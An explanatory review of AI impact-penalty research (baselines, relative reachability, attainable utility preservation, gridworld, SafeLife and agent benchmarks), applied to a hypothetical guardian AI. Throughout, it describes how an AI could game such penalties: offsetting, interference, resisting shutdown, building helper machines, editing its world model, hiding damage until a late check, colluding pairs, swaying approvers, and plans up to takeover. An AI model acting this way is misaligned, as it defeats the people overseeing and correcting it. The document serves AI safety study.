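The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows a problem with this baseline in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the AI crosses the room on an unrelated errand. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world no longer matches its starting state, so the AI is penalised even though it had no part in the change. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. This is an example of interference, in which an AI stops people or nature from changing things in order to lower its own measured impact.

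The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the AI had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the AI has no reason to touch it. But suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the designer rewards the AI for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. The AI takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt. Cancelling the wanted effects of a task in this way is called offsetting. An AI that cured cancer under this baseline might then kill enough people to return the death rate to its old level.

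*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing at the present step, given everything it has done so far. The AI is penalised only once for moving the vase, at the step when it moves it. At the next step the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would only add another penalty.

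Sometimes, though, people want an AI to undo what it has done. Suppose the AI opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. An AI that looks ahead is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the stepwise baseline already includes a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and recommends going back to the inaction baseline.

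They argue that the difference lies in what the task is for. Saving the vase from the belt is the purpose of that task, whereas opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. They suggest making the task reward cover the purpose, by rewarding the AI for every moment the vase is intact and not just for lifting it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that an AI which keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist shutdown. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the penalty for other side effects. They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

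Both baselines that involve doing nothing also assume that doing nothing is harmless. If an AI driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so an AI compared against that baseline would get hardly any penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

### Could anyone tell that the AI was ever on?

The earliest detailed measures are theoretical. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that would work even for a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal such as "make paperclips". They cap the task reward but not the penalty, so no amount of success can offset the penalty for an enormous impact.

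Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a real probability, the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the event that the signal gets through *X*. One of their measures then uses a list of billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices in Shanghai. For every possible combination of values *V*, the AI estimates how likely it is with *X* and without *X*, and the penalty is the largest difference:

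*R* = max |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | not *X*)|

The AI only estimates the billions of facts, so nobody has to measure them. The idea is that even a superintelligence couldn't take over the world without changing some of them.

Another measure treats an AI as low-impact if nobody could later tell whether it had ever run. If no trace remains of a particular Londoner of the nineteenth century, that person probably had little effect on the present. To turn this into a number, imagine an ideal reasoner examining the world 50 years after the start signal. It receives a growing random sample of all the evidence and keeps comparing two hypotheses, that the AI was on and that it was off. Let ρ (rho) be the share of the evidence it needs before the data are, on average, ten times likelier under one hypothesis than under the other. An AI that had covered the planet with factories would give itself away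 almost at once, so ρ would be tiny. An AI that had filtered some spam might have a ρ close to 1. (Armstrong and Levinstein define the penalty *R* as ρ itself, but ρ rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so the sign has to be reversed for the penalty to work.)

Using an ideal reasoner makes the test strict, because an AI couldn't pass just by hiding its effects from ordinary people. The test may be too strict. If an AI does anything useful, people will talk about it, and that could change economic policy or the later development of AI. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that there may then be no penalty weight at which the AI does something without having a large impact.

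They also had to deal with chaos, where small actions can have large effects. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast changed the government, but many other small events could have done so too. They therefore count only changes that someone could have predicted.

### Counting lost options

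Later measures were simple enough to run. They start from reachability, which is how easily the AI can get from one state of the world to another. If the shortest route from *x* to *y* takes *N* steps, the reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) is γ^*N*, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. If no route exists, the reachability is 0.

A designer could simply penalise the AI for making the baseline state hard to reach. But then every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, whether the AI breaks one vase or a hundred. If the task itself requires something irreversible, like breaking eggs for an omelette, the AI has nothing further to lose by setting fire to the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure, relative reachability, instead goes through every possible state *x* and averages the losses:

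*d*(*s*, *s*′) = average over *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. For each goal *i*, *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the best score the AI could get from state *s* if it did pursue that goal. The penalty is the average change in these scores, whether up or down:

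*d*(*s*, *s*′) = average over *i* of |*V*ᵢ(*s*) − *V*ᵢ(*s*′)|

(The 2019 version divides the total change by the AI's total ability to achieve the goals if it does nothing. The simple average is from a later version.)

A world of six squares is small enough to work out by hand:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts here | Vase | Goal |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The AI can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each move. Walking through the vase takes two moves and scores 0.8, while going around it takes four and scores 0.6, so without a penalty the AI breaks the vase.

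The AI can stand on any of the other five squares while the vase is intact, and on any of the six once it is broken, which makes 11 possible states. With the vase intact, the AI can eventually reach all 11, but after breaking it, the AI can reach only 6. Using the stepwise baseline, and ignoring how long each route takes, relative reachability gives a penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45, for breaking the vase and no penalty for going around it. The AI takes the longer route if 0.45 × λ exceeds the 0.2 it loses by going around, so λ must be above 0.44.

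Suppose the attainable utility penalty uses three auxiliary goals, which are to put flowers in the vase, to stand in the bottom left corner and to stand in the bottom right corner. Each is worth 1 if the AI can achieve it. Breaking the vase takes the first from 1 to 0 and doesn't change the other two. The penalty is the average change, 1/3, and the AI goes around the vase if λ is above 0.6.

The two measures agree so far, but they differ when somebody is about to switch the AI off and it can press a button to prevent this. Pressing the button lets the AI achieve any of the three goals, none of which it could achieve once switched off. Attainable utility gives this the maximum penalty of 1, because all three scores change. Relative reachability counts only losses, and the AI loses just one of the 12 states, "switched off". Turner and colleagues count gains too, so that an AI is penalised for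 preventing its own shutdown. Designers who discover a mistake in the task reward need an AI that lets them correct it.

Somebody who already knew that the vase mattered would naturally choose flowers in the vase as a goal. Surprisingly, random goals also worked in the 2019 paper, and the example with six squares suggests why. Suppose each auxiliary goal assigns random values to the 11 states, and the best the AI can do is to reach the most valuable state and stay there. The vase is intact in 5 of the 11 states, so the chance that the most valuable state has an intact vase is 5/11. With five such goals, the chance that the AI could break the vase and still reach the best state for every goal is (6/11)⁵, or about 5%. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five random goals were enough.

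### What happened in the gridworlds?

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure on small grids like this one. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They gave a score of 1 for the behaviour they wanted and 0 for the unwanted behaviour they were testing for, such as interference or offsetting.

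In two tests, a badly designed penalty was much worse than none. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but adding relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline reduced the score to 0, because the agent took the customer's food. With the conveyor-belt vase, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but relative reachability with the inaction baseline could reduce the score to 0 through offsetting.

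Some of the penalties helped in a third test, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The agent with no penalty and the agent that only tried to keep the baseline state reachable both scored 0, because both routes are irreversible. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

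These scores benefit from how the penalty weights were chosen. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of good behaviour that the agent never saw. A guardian's makers would have no such measure for choosing a weight.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests in 2019. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. Most agents had a perfect model of their world, planned nine steps ahead, and used 30 random auxiliary goals.

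| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
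| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, gains and losses | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With no penalty, the agent headed straight for the goal, pushing the crate into the corner in one test and bumping into the person in another. Only the last version passed every test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass as well if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the results are better evidence about those two choices than about whether to count states or goals. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model for looking ahead, failed the off-switch test.

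One reason to care about side effects is that people may want the AI to do something else after its current task. The future-tasks method, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, therefore gives the AI a bonus for being able to complete a random next task. If each task *i* is to reach a certain state, which takes *N*ᵢ(*s*) steps from the present state *s*, the bonus is proportional to the average of γ^*N*ᵢ(*s*) over all tasks.

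On its own, this bonus gives the AI an incentive to interfere, because some future tasks involve the sushi. The method therefore adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents start the next task, and the AI earns the bonus only when the slower one finishes, which replaces *N*ᵢ(*s*) with the larger of *N*ᵢ(*s*) and *N*ᵢ(*s*′). If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent never completes a task that needs it, and the AI gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method removes the incentive to interfere in any world without chance events. They leave open how to handle chance in practice, for example when a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase.

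In experiments, an exact version of the method with the second agent caused no side effects on the grids where it could be run, and it left the sushi alone. But it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that approximated the method could handle that puzzle, and caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

### A larger test

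*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Small disturbances can spread a long way. The first agents trained on it did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, whose worlds have billions of states, too many to compare every pair. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on its real task with the penalty. The researchers scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, though neither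 the task reward nor the penalty was explicitly based on those patterns.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

It is impressive that using one meaningless goal achieved this much, and that the agent sometimes also did its task better. A cruder method penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. This led to fewer side effects in two of the three tasks where no new cells appeared at random, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells did appear at random, the agent usually earned no reward under this penalty.

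Still, between a quarter and three quarters of the damage remained, and the agents were playing levels they had trained on. Cutting side effects by 61% is a good result in a game, but it would be less reassuring if plan E were among the side effects that remained.

### Why the reviews were cautious

Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned against relying on this, because designers might take a million small steps through the range where the AI does nothing and then step over the safe range into the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues agree that no fixed step size rules this out. In the running example, any weight from about 0.9 to 70 led to plan B, but that calculation used true harm. An impact measure might have a much narrower safe range, or none.

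Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where no weight on the side-effect penalty works. The AI earns reward for production and loses reward for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction gives off a lot of oxygen and another gives off a smaller mass of poison, so the poisonous reaction gets the smaller penalty. A higher weight shuts the plant down, and a lower one allows more waste of either kind. The penalty has to take into account which waste is bad, so the designer again has to specify what people value.

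More capable AIs could make the problem worse. An AI with a detailed model of the weather will predict that nearly everything it does changes the weather somewhere, so it will treat every action as high-impact and do nothing. If the designers lower the penalty's weight so that the AI will act, the penalty may no longer stop it from causing a hurricane.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe more ways a capable AI could get around a penalty. Attainable utility preservation measures what the AI itself can do, so the AI could build a second machine without the penalty or persuade a person to act for it. The AI also calculates its impact using its own model of the world, and it could lower the penalty by changing that model so that its actions appear harmless. Naiff and Goel found little research on this second problem, although they consider it as important as the choice of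 baseline.

### Specify the measure or learn it?

By 2021, Victoria Krakovna had concluded that a useful impact measure probably can't be neutral about values. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Krakovna gave the example of an AI that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Usually nobody would care, but they might if the water in the bucket was special, and a count of reachable states doesn't include that information unless somebody adds it. Krakovna still thought a separate impact measure might have the advantage of being easier for people to inspect than one large learned description of everything they want.

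Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had proposed skipping the formula. The AI would learn to predict which changes people would call problematic, and avoid those. Christiano argued that this should work at least as well as a specified measure. Suppose the AI can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and that 1% of big changes are important. A reasonable learner will then predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. If the designers make it cautious enough about that 1%, it will avoid or report big changes, just as an AI with an impact penalty would. Christiano also thought that machine learning had a better record than definitions written by hand, and that "low impact" was unlikely to have a clean definition.

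Yudkowsky answered by calculating how many changes people could check. Suppose ten people review the changes that the AI reports, and each can do 4 careful checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the AI ranks the catastrophic change 1,000th on its list, they won't get to it. Christiano's learner may well assign the right probability to each change and still list far too many for people to check.

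Yudkowsky also worried that a network trained on examples of objectionable changes might learn a peculiar rule that fits all of them but fails on a new kind of plan, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If low impact has a simple core, and researchers understand it, they can check whether the AI has learned it. Christiano agreed that the hardest test would be the move from a weak AI with simple plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, some of which might only look low-impact.

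Naiff and Goel give two reasons to think that learning impact is easier than learning values. First, overestimating impact does fairly little harm, since it only makes the AI less useful. Second, people agree more about what is important than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act. An AI could therefore treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. But with eight billion people in the world, someone might object to almost any action on these grounds, which would leave the AI able to do very little.

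Christiano seems to have been right that nobody would find a clean definition soon. The chemical plant and bucket of water cases both support this, as does Krakovna's change of emphasis. Yudkowsky is concerned about AIs more capable than the people checking them, and none of the gridworld experiments tested such AIs.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Work on specified measures slowed after 2020. About three quarters of the posts listed on LessWrong's *Impact Regularization* page date from 2018 to 2020. Meanwhile, language models began to act as agents that send email and edit files, and researchers started measuring the side effects of using real tools.

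*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contains a trap, such as an ambiguous request or a chance to do more than the user asked. A program checks the record of each run for success and for unauthorised actions, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Unauthorised side effects occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed their tasks about equally often, so a model's success rate is a poor predictor of its side effects.

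Ambiguous requests were the main problem, with a violation rate of 38.8%, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other traps. A penalty on the size of changes would do little to prevent these violations, because an email to the wrong Anna changes the world about as much as an email to the right one. The agent needs to find out which Anna the user meant.

To learn what people object to, an AI has to recognise side effects. *AgentHorizon* (2026) asked ten AI judges to find and classify mistakes made by computer-use agents. GPT-5.5 was the best at identifying bad side effects, but it correctly labelled only 24.1% of the 232 cases, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. Two judges identified none of the side effects. Some judges may have noticed that something was wrong but put it in another category. Even so, an AI that can't tell a side effect from a misunderstanding would be unreliable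 at penalising side effects.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable utility preservation penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with the learned judgement of several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The overseers score each action the agent is considering and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. As in attainable utility preservation, an action therefore incurs a penalty even if every overseer considers it safer than the default.

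Their main advance concerns the weight, which adjusts itself as the agent works. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 if something bad happened and 0 if nothing did, and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α (alpha) is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will accept, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.95η and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05η. The weight stays level when there are 19 harmless actions for every bad one, which is a 5% rate. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate will not exceed the target, even in a hostile environment, if a high enough weight makes the agent safe. In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that was trying to cause harm, and there were far fewer ethical violations in a set of text-based games. The actual rates came close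 to the targets in both tests.

This largely solves the problem of choosing a weight for an agent that makes many small, recoverable mistakes. But the system can correct only for bad outcomes it has observed, and the guarantee covers only their average rate. An agent that edits code can make a mistake one time in twenty and learn from it, but if a guardian carries out plan E, nobody will be left to raise the weight.

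## Would an impact penalty let a guardian AI do its job safely?

A guardian's makers have to get its penalty right before launch, and the guardian's task makes that harder. In the running example, a rival AI has a 90% chance of arising if the guardian does nothing. Preventing the rival is an enormous change from what would have happened, so an impact measure that doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones counts the guardian's success as impact, along with any damage it causes.

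Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, suggests a test for reduced impact. Someone predicting the future doesn't much need to know what a reduced-impact AI wants, whereas the goal of an unrestricted superintelligence is the most important fact to know. By this test, no guardian that works can have reduced impact, even if it acts only by sending polite letters, because anyone predicting the next 20 years would very much want to know about it.

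### How much room is left for error?

Suppose the penalty counts both the true harm *h* and the rise in the chance of success above plan A's 0.10. The guardian then maximises

*p* − *w* × (*h* + *p* − 0.10)

| Plan | Rise in success | Harm | Total impact | Chosen when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 0.99 |
| B: persuades governments | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 | About 0.47 to 0.99 |
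| C: disables chips | 0.87 | 0.20 | 1.07 | About 0.06 to 0.47 |
| D: takes over governments | 0.895 | 0.60 | 1.495 | About 0.012 to 0.06 |
| E: kills everyone | 0.8999 | 1 | 1.8999 | Below about 0.012 |

About 99% of plan B's impact is what the makers asked for. When the penalty counts this impact as well as harm, the highest penalty weight that leads the AI to choose plan B is only about twice the lowest, down from 78 times when the penalty counted only harm.

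A weight of 5, which was comfortably safe before, now makes the guardian useless. Its makers would presumably respond by lowering the weight. If they divided it by ten each time, they would have about a one in three chance of getting plan B. Otherwise, they would go straight from a guardian that does nothing to one that disables chips. Halving the weight each time is just small enough a step to guarantee plan B, but the makers would need the table to know that. At a weight of 0.05, the guardian takes over the world's governments.

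Slowly relaxing a strict penalty, as Turner and colleagues suggested, is safe as long as a catastrophe has many times the impact of a reasonable plan. If only harm counts, the takeover has 60 times the impact of plan B, which leaves a wide safety margin. If success counts too, the margin is much smaller, because the takeover has only 2.1 times the impact of plan B.

An early version of attainable utility preservation measured impact in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and gave the AI a budget in those units. That could work well for an AI that tidies a warehouse. For a guardian, suppose making one paperclip has an impact of one billionth on the scale above. Plan B would then need a budget of 710 million paperclips and plan C 1.07 billion, and it is hard to imagine anyone setting such a budget with confidence.

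### When doing nothing means disaster

The choice of baseline can make things much worse. Suppose, as before, that a rival would kill everyone, so that people keep on average *p* × (1 − *h*) of what they value, which is 10% if the guardian does nothing. Now suppose the impact measure depends only on this average and penalises any change from 10%.

| Plan | Average share that people keep | Change from doing nothing |
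|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.792 | 0.692 |
| C | 0.776 | 0.676 |
| D | 0.398 | 0.298 |
| E | 0 | 0.10 |

Of the four plans in which the guardian acts, killing everyone has the lowest impact, because the baseline is already nearly as bad. If the guardian maximises *p* minus *w* times the impact, it chooses plan E when *w* is below about 9 and does nothing when *w* is higher, so it never chooses plan B.

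A richer measure would count other differences between a world emptied by the guardian and one emptied by a rival, but most of those differences wouldn't matter with no one left alive. The makers could instead compare the world with its state on launch day, when people are still alive. Extinction would then count as a large change again, but the guardian would also have a reason to keep everything else as it was.

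### Familiar failures in a guardian

That reason is a form of interference. If a guardian freezes society as it was on launch day, nobody invents superintelligence, so the guardian completes its task and also lowers its penalty. In most of the gridworld tests, by contrast, interference had nothing to do with the AI's task.

If the makers use the inaction baseline but exclude rivals from the comparison, the guardian has a reason to make people behave as if it had never been switched on. Researchers would continue projects that kept failing for no apparent reason. Like Tegmark's gatekeeper, the guardian might alter the memories of anyone who became suspicious, including its makers.

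Penalizing changes to a long list of unrelated facts about the world wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeover. In a 2012 post, Armstrong suggested including the volume of sewage in every city, but acknowledged that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos without changing such figures much. For example, a guardian that ran every government could keep the sewage figures steady.

Offsetting would mean restoring the chance that a rival arises. At a weight of 0.7, plan B incurs a penalty of about 0.50, nearly all of it for succeeding, so the guardian has a strong incentive to cancel its success if it can keep its reward. It can't let rivals through if the reward depends on there being none. If the makers instead reward it for closing dangerous projects, it could close them and then start new ones, or build a device that launches a hostile AI at random with the original probability. If the reward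 covers 20 years and the penalty covers the period afterwards, it could guard for 20 years and publish a design for a rival the next day.

An impact penalty can also be applied too late. A comment on *Reduced impact AI*, a post about using such an AI to aim a laser at a comet, considers a penalty based only on the state of the world after 50 years. The AI could "run amok for 49 years" and spend the last one putting everything back. The comment suggests another check at 60 years, to catch anything the AI had hidden from the first. Similarly, a guardian judged only at the end of a 20-year mandate could rule the world for 19 years and then restore elections. Checking a guardian continuously seems safer, because people also care about what happens during those 19 years.

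Guardians might also come in pairs, since few makers would want such an important system to have no backup. Suppose each guardian would do the whole job if the other didn't. Each could then calculate that its own impact is close to zero, because the other would act in its place, and so it would incur almost no penalty. If each expects the other to carry out plan E, neither is penalized for going first. A single guardian could produce the same effect by building its own backup.

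Armstrong and Levinstein note that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist or what they do, but they call this a patch and say that running out of objections to an idea doesn't prove it is safe.

### Does keeping impact low require power?

If an impact measure counts every effect on the weather in full, the guardian gets the maximum penalty whatever it does, so the penalty can't deter it from sending a storm over a data centre. Counting only predictable effects, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, removes this problem but gives the guardian a reason not to find out who will get hurt. For example, it could release something that corrodes chips without working out which hospitals would lose their computers.

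In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky raised an objection that applies to the whole approach. An AI built to keep the entire world close to a baseline has to counteract every small disturbance it causes, and might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to do so. Giving an AI a huge penalty to minimise therefore seemed to him likely to produce something that would exert "lots and lots of power".

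Another participant replied that the AI can always do nothing, so if success is worth at most 1, it won't accept a penalty above 1. The makers therefore need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1 and at least one useful action a penalty below 1. The participant gave the example of an AI in a well-insulated box, with a penalty that covers only the world outside the box over the next hour. After 30 minutes, the makers destroy everything in the box except a short answer, which they read once the hour is over. A sceptic asked what the penalty added, since the makers could instead build an AI that cared only about the next hour, limit the length of its answer and blow up its computer.

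The participants also disagreed about butterfly effects. Suppose the AI's answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Yudkowsky imagined the AI working this out, escaping from the box and destroying Florida in the way that most resembled a hurricane. The other side answered that a hurricane depends on so many uncertain events that, as far as the AI can tell, a sneeze hardly changes its probability. This seems right for most sneezes, but a third participant pointed out that some effects of an answer are predictable, for example if it completes a proof that leads to a new source of energy.

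The reply to Yudkowsky works for the box because the makers can tolerate an AI that usually does nothing. In the running example, inaction scores 0.10 and no plan can be worth more than 1 before the penalty, so a guardian will reject any plan with a penalty above 0.90. But its makers want it to act worldwide for 20 years, so they must set the penalty's weight low enough to allow that. Once it is acting, it can gain by making further efforts to reduce its penalty, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

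### Exempting success

An obvious fix is to tell the guardian not to count its own success as impact. If the makers can do this cleanly, the penalty again covers only harm, and the guardian chooses plan B at any penalty weight from about 0.9 to 70.

An impact penalty has to exempt the effects that count as part of success, and these are hard to specify. Someone who orders an AI to paint cars pink wants people to notice the colour, so they might exempt every consequence of the cars being pink. If the AI uses paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, that exemption could also cover anything else the nanomachines consume. The owner might instead exempt only the consequences that most ways of painting a car would have. But an AI ordered to shut down a nuclear power station should prevent a radioactive leak even if most ways of shutting it down would cause one, and this rule would exempt the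 leak. Each attempt to separate acceptable from unacceptable consequences seems to bring back the value judgements that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

A loose exemption could let a guardian ignore most of the harm of a takeover. Suppose the makers exempt everything that follows from people being unable to build a rival, and the guardian decides that this covers four-fifths of the harm from plan D, the takeover. The harm counted against plan D then falls from 0.60 to 0.12. At a weight of 1, plan D scores 0.875 and plan B scores 0.79. The makers could still get plan B by setting the weight above about 1.8, but if the exemption covered all of plan D's harm, no weight would be high enough.

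Alignment researchers once discussed whether a low-impact AI could carry out orders like "make money" or "win this war", which unavoidably have many side effects. A supporter of the idea suggested giving the AI a model of the world that people can understand, and the goal of setting one variable in that model to a certain value at a certain time. The AI could then separate the effects of reaching the goal from the effects of the methods it used. If a robot builds a house, for example, somebody being able to live there is an effect of the house, while a flattened garden is an effect of the building work. The AI's makers would exempt the first kind of effect, score the rest cautiously, and check that nothing else was going to happen.

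This would help with a guardian, because the deaths in plan E are part of the method and so the penalty would still count them. The sceptic in the exchange doubted that anyone could do the scoring without a full account of human values, since an AI can make money by selling useful gadgets or the design of a biological weapon. The supporter answered that the scores could simply be conservative, but conceded that most of the difficulty now lay in connecting the AI's model to human concepts. The supporter also recommended replacing "win this war" with specific military objectives, because much of what people mean by winning is psychological and social. "Prevent every rival" would probably have to be replaced in the same way, which would turn a single mandate into a long series of smaller orders.

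Another repair, a variant of attainable utility preservation, penalises only gains in the AI's own power. It drops the auxiliary goals and measures how much better the AI has become at pursuing its main goal. Critics pointed out that this can't prevent side effects that don't make the AI more powerful, and that researchers had apparently tested it only in a small off-switch experiment. The variant suits a guardian particularly badly because it would penalise the AI for becoming better at preventing rivals, which is its main goal.

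### Comparing the guardian with good luck

Armstrong and Levinstein look for narrower exceptions. The simplest is to keep the AI in a sealed box and apply the penalty to everything it does except the contents and consequences of one message. Such a guardian could write the evidence that governments receive in plan B but couldn't disable any chips itself. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous, since the penalty doesn't limit it.

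A more ingenious version compares the AI's success with a lucky guess. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement, so a world where the AI chose well has to resemble one where the random process happened to choose the same sort of winner. The AI can make a lucky result much more likely, but it can't change the world in other ways without being penalized.

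This fits the running example surprisingly well. The guardian's makers could announce after 20 years that no rival had arisen. Without a guardian, that announcement would have a 10% chance of being true. The penalty would compare a successful guardian's world with the lucky worlds where no rival arose anyway. Neither contains a rival, so the guardian would not be penalised for succeeding, and the wide range of safe weights would return, provided that the measure detects harm. The penalty would probably favour persuasion too, because people presumably agreed on a ban in some of the lucky worlds, whereas an AI took over in very few of them.

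However, the method ignores worlds without an announcement, so a guardian might escape the penalty by killing the people who would make the announcement. The makers could prevent this by rewarding the guardian only if somebody makes the announcement. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that ordering an AI to bring about an announcement would be very dangerous, because the announcement is only loosely connected with what people want. The makers would then be relying on the penalty to catch a false announcement.

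The method also works best for short mandates. If the chance of avoiding a rival by luck is 10% over 20 years, it is one in ten billion over 200 years. Worlds that lucky would be strange, and civilisation might have collapsed in many of them, so they would be a poor model for a guardian to follow.

Armstrong and Levinstein also find a use for the problem of paired AIs. In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other. Each considers only what would happen if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own answer would make little difference. Both therefore give the right coordinate, and their combined impact is very large. Neither has any reason to put anything dangerous in its answer.

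This arrangement fails if Alice can see that Bob is switched on, because she then has to act on an assumption she knows is false. A guardian that watches the world for 20 years would certainly notice the other AI. Armstrong and Levinstein consider teaching the AIs a general idea of low impact, which they could keep using after they notice each other. But an AI could learn the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". This rule satisfies every requirement when the other AI is assumed to be off, and nobody has a reliable way to exclude such rules.

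### Alarms and abort buttons

An impact measure could also be used to warn human operators about a plan's side effects. The guardian would list the large effects of each plan, starting with the largest, and the operators would decide which ones to allow. People would then still make the value judgements. It would do no harm for the measure to count the guardian's success as an impact, because operators who saw "prevents rival AIs" at the top of the list could approve it and review the other effects.

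The makers also have more room for error. Suppose the guardian reports to the operators any plan with harm above a set threshold. With any threshold between 0.01 and 0.20, it reports plans C, D and E and lets B go ahead. If the makers set the threshold too low, the operators also have to read about plan B, which takes them some time.

Operators can check only a limited number of reports, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Christiano, and a guardian racing against a secret project may not have time to wait for them. It would also have a reason to influence the people who approve its plans, especially if their approval removed a penalty. This is a reason to prefer a guardian that treats the operators' decision as a fixed requirement and gains nothing from their approval. Even so, the alarm seems to me the most practical use of an impact measure for a guardian, because it only requires a rough estimate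 of which effects are big.

An alarm is less useful once a plan is under way. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI that makes self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. Switching off the AI wouldn't necessarily stop the nanomachines. If the plan is abortable, the AI has built them so that a single instruction, given at any time, makes them and all their copies quietly destroy themselves. The steps already taken and the abort then have very little combined effect on the world.

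Some of the guardian's plans could meet this requirement. Governments can repeal a ban, and a guardian that disables chips could lock them and keep a way to unlock them, rather than permanently destroying them by melting. An abort button can't bring people back to life, so the requirement rules out plan E. It is less clear whether a takeover could meet the requirement. The guardian might be able to hand power back, but only if someone it governs can still reach the abort button.

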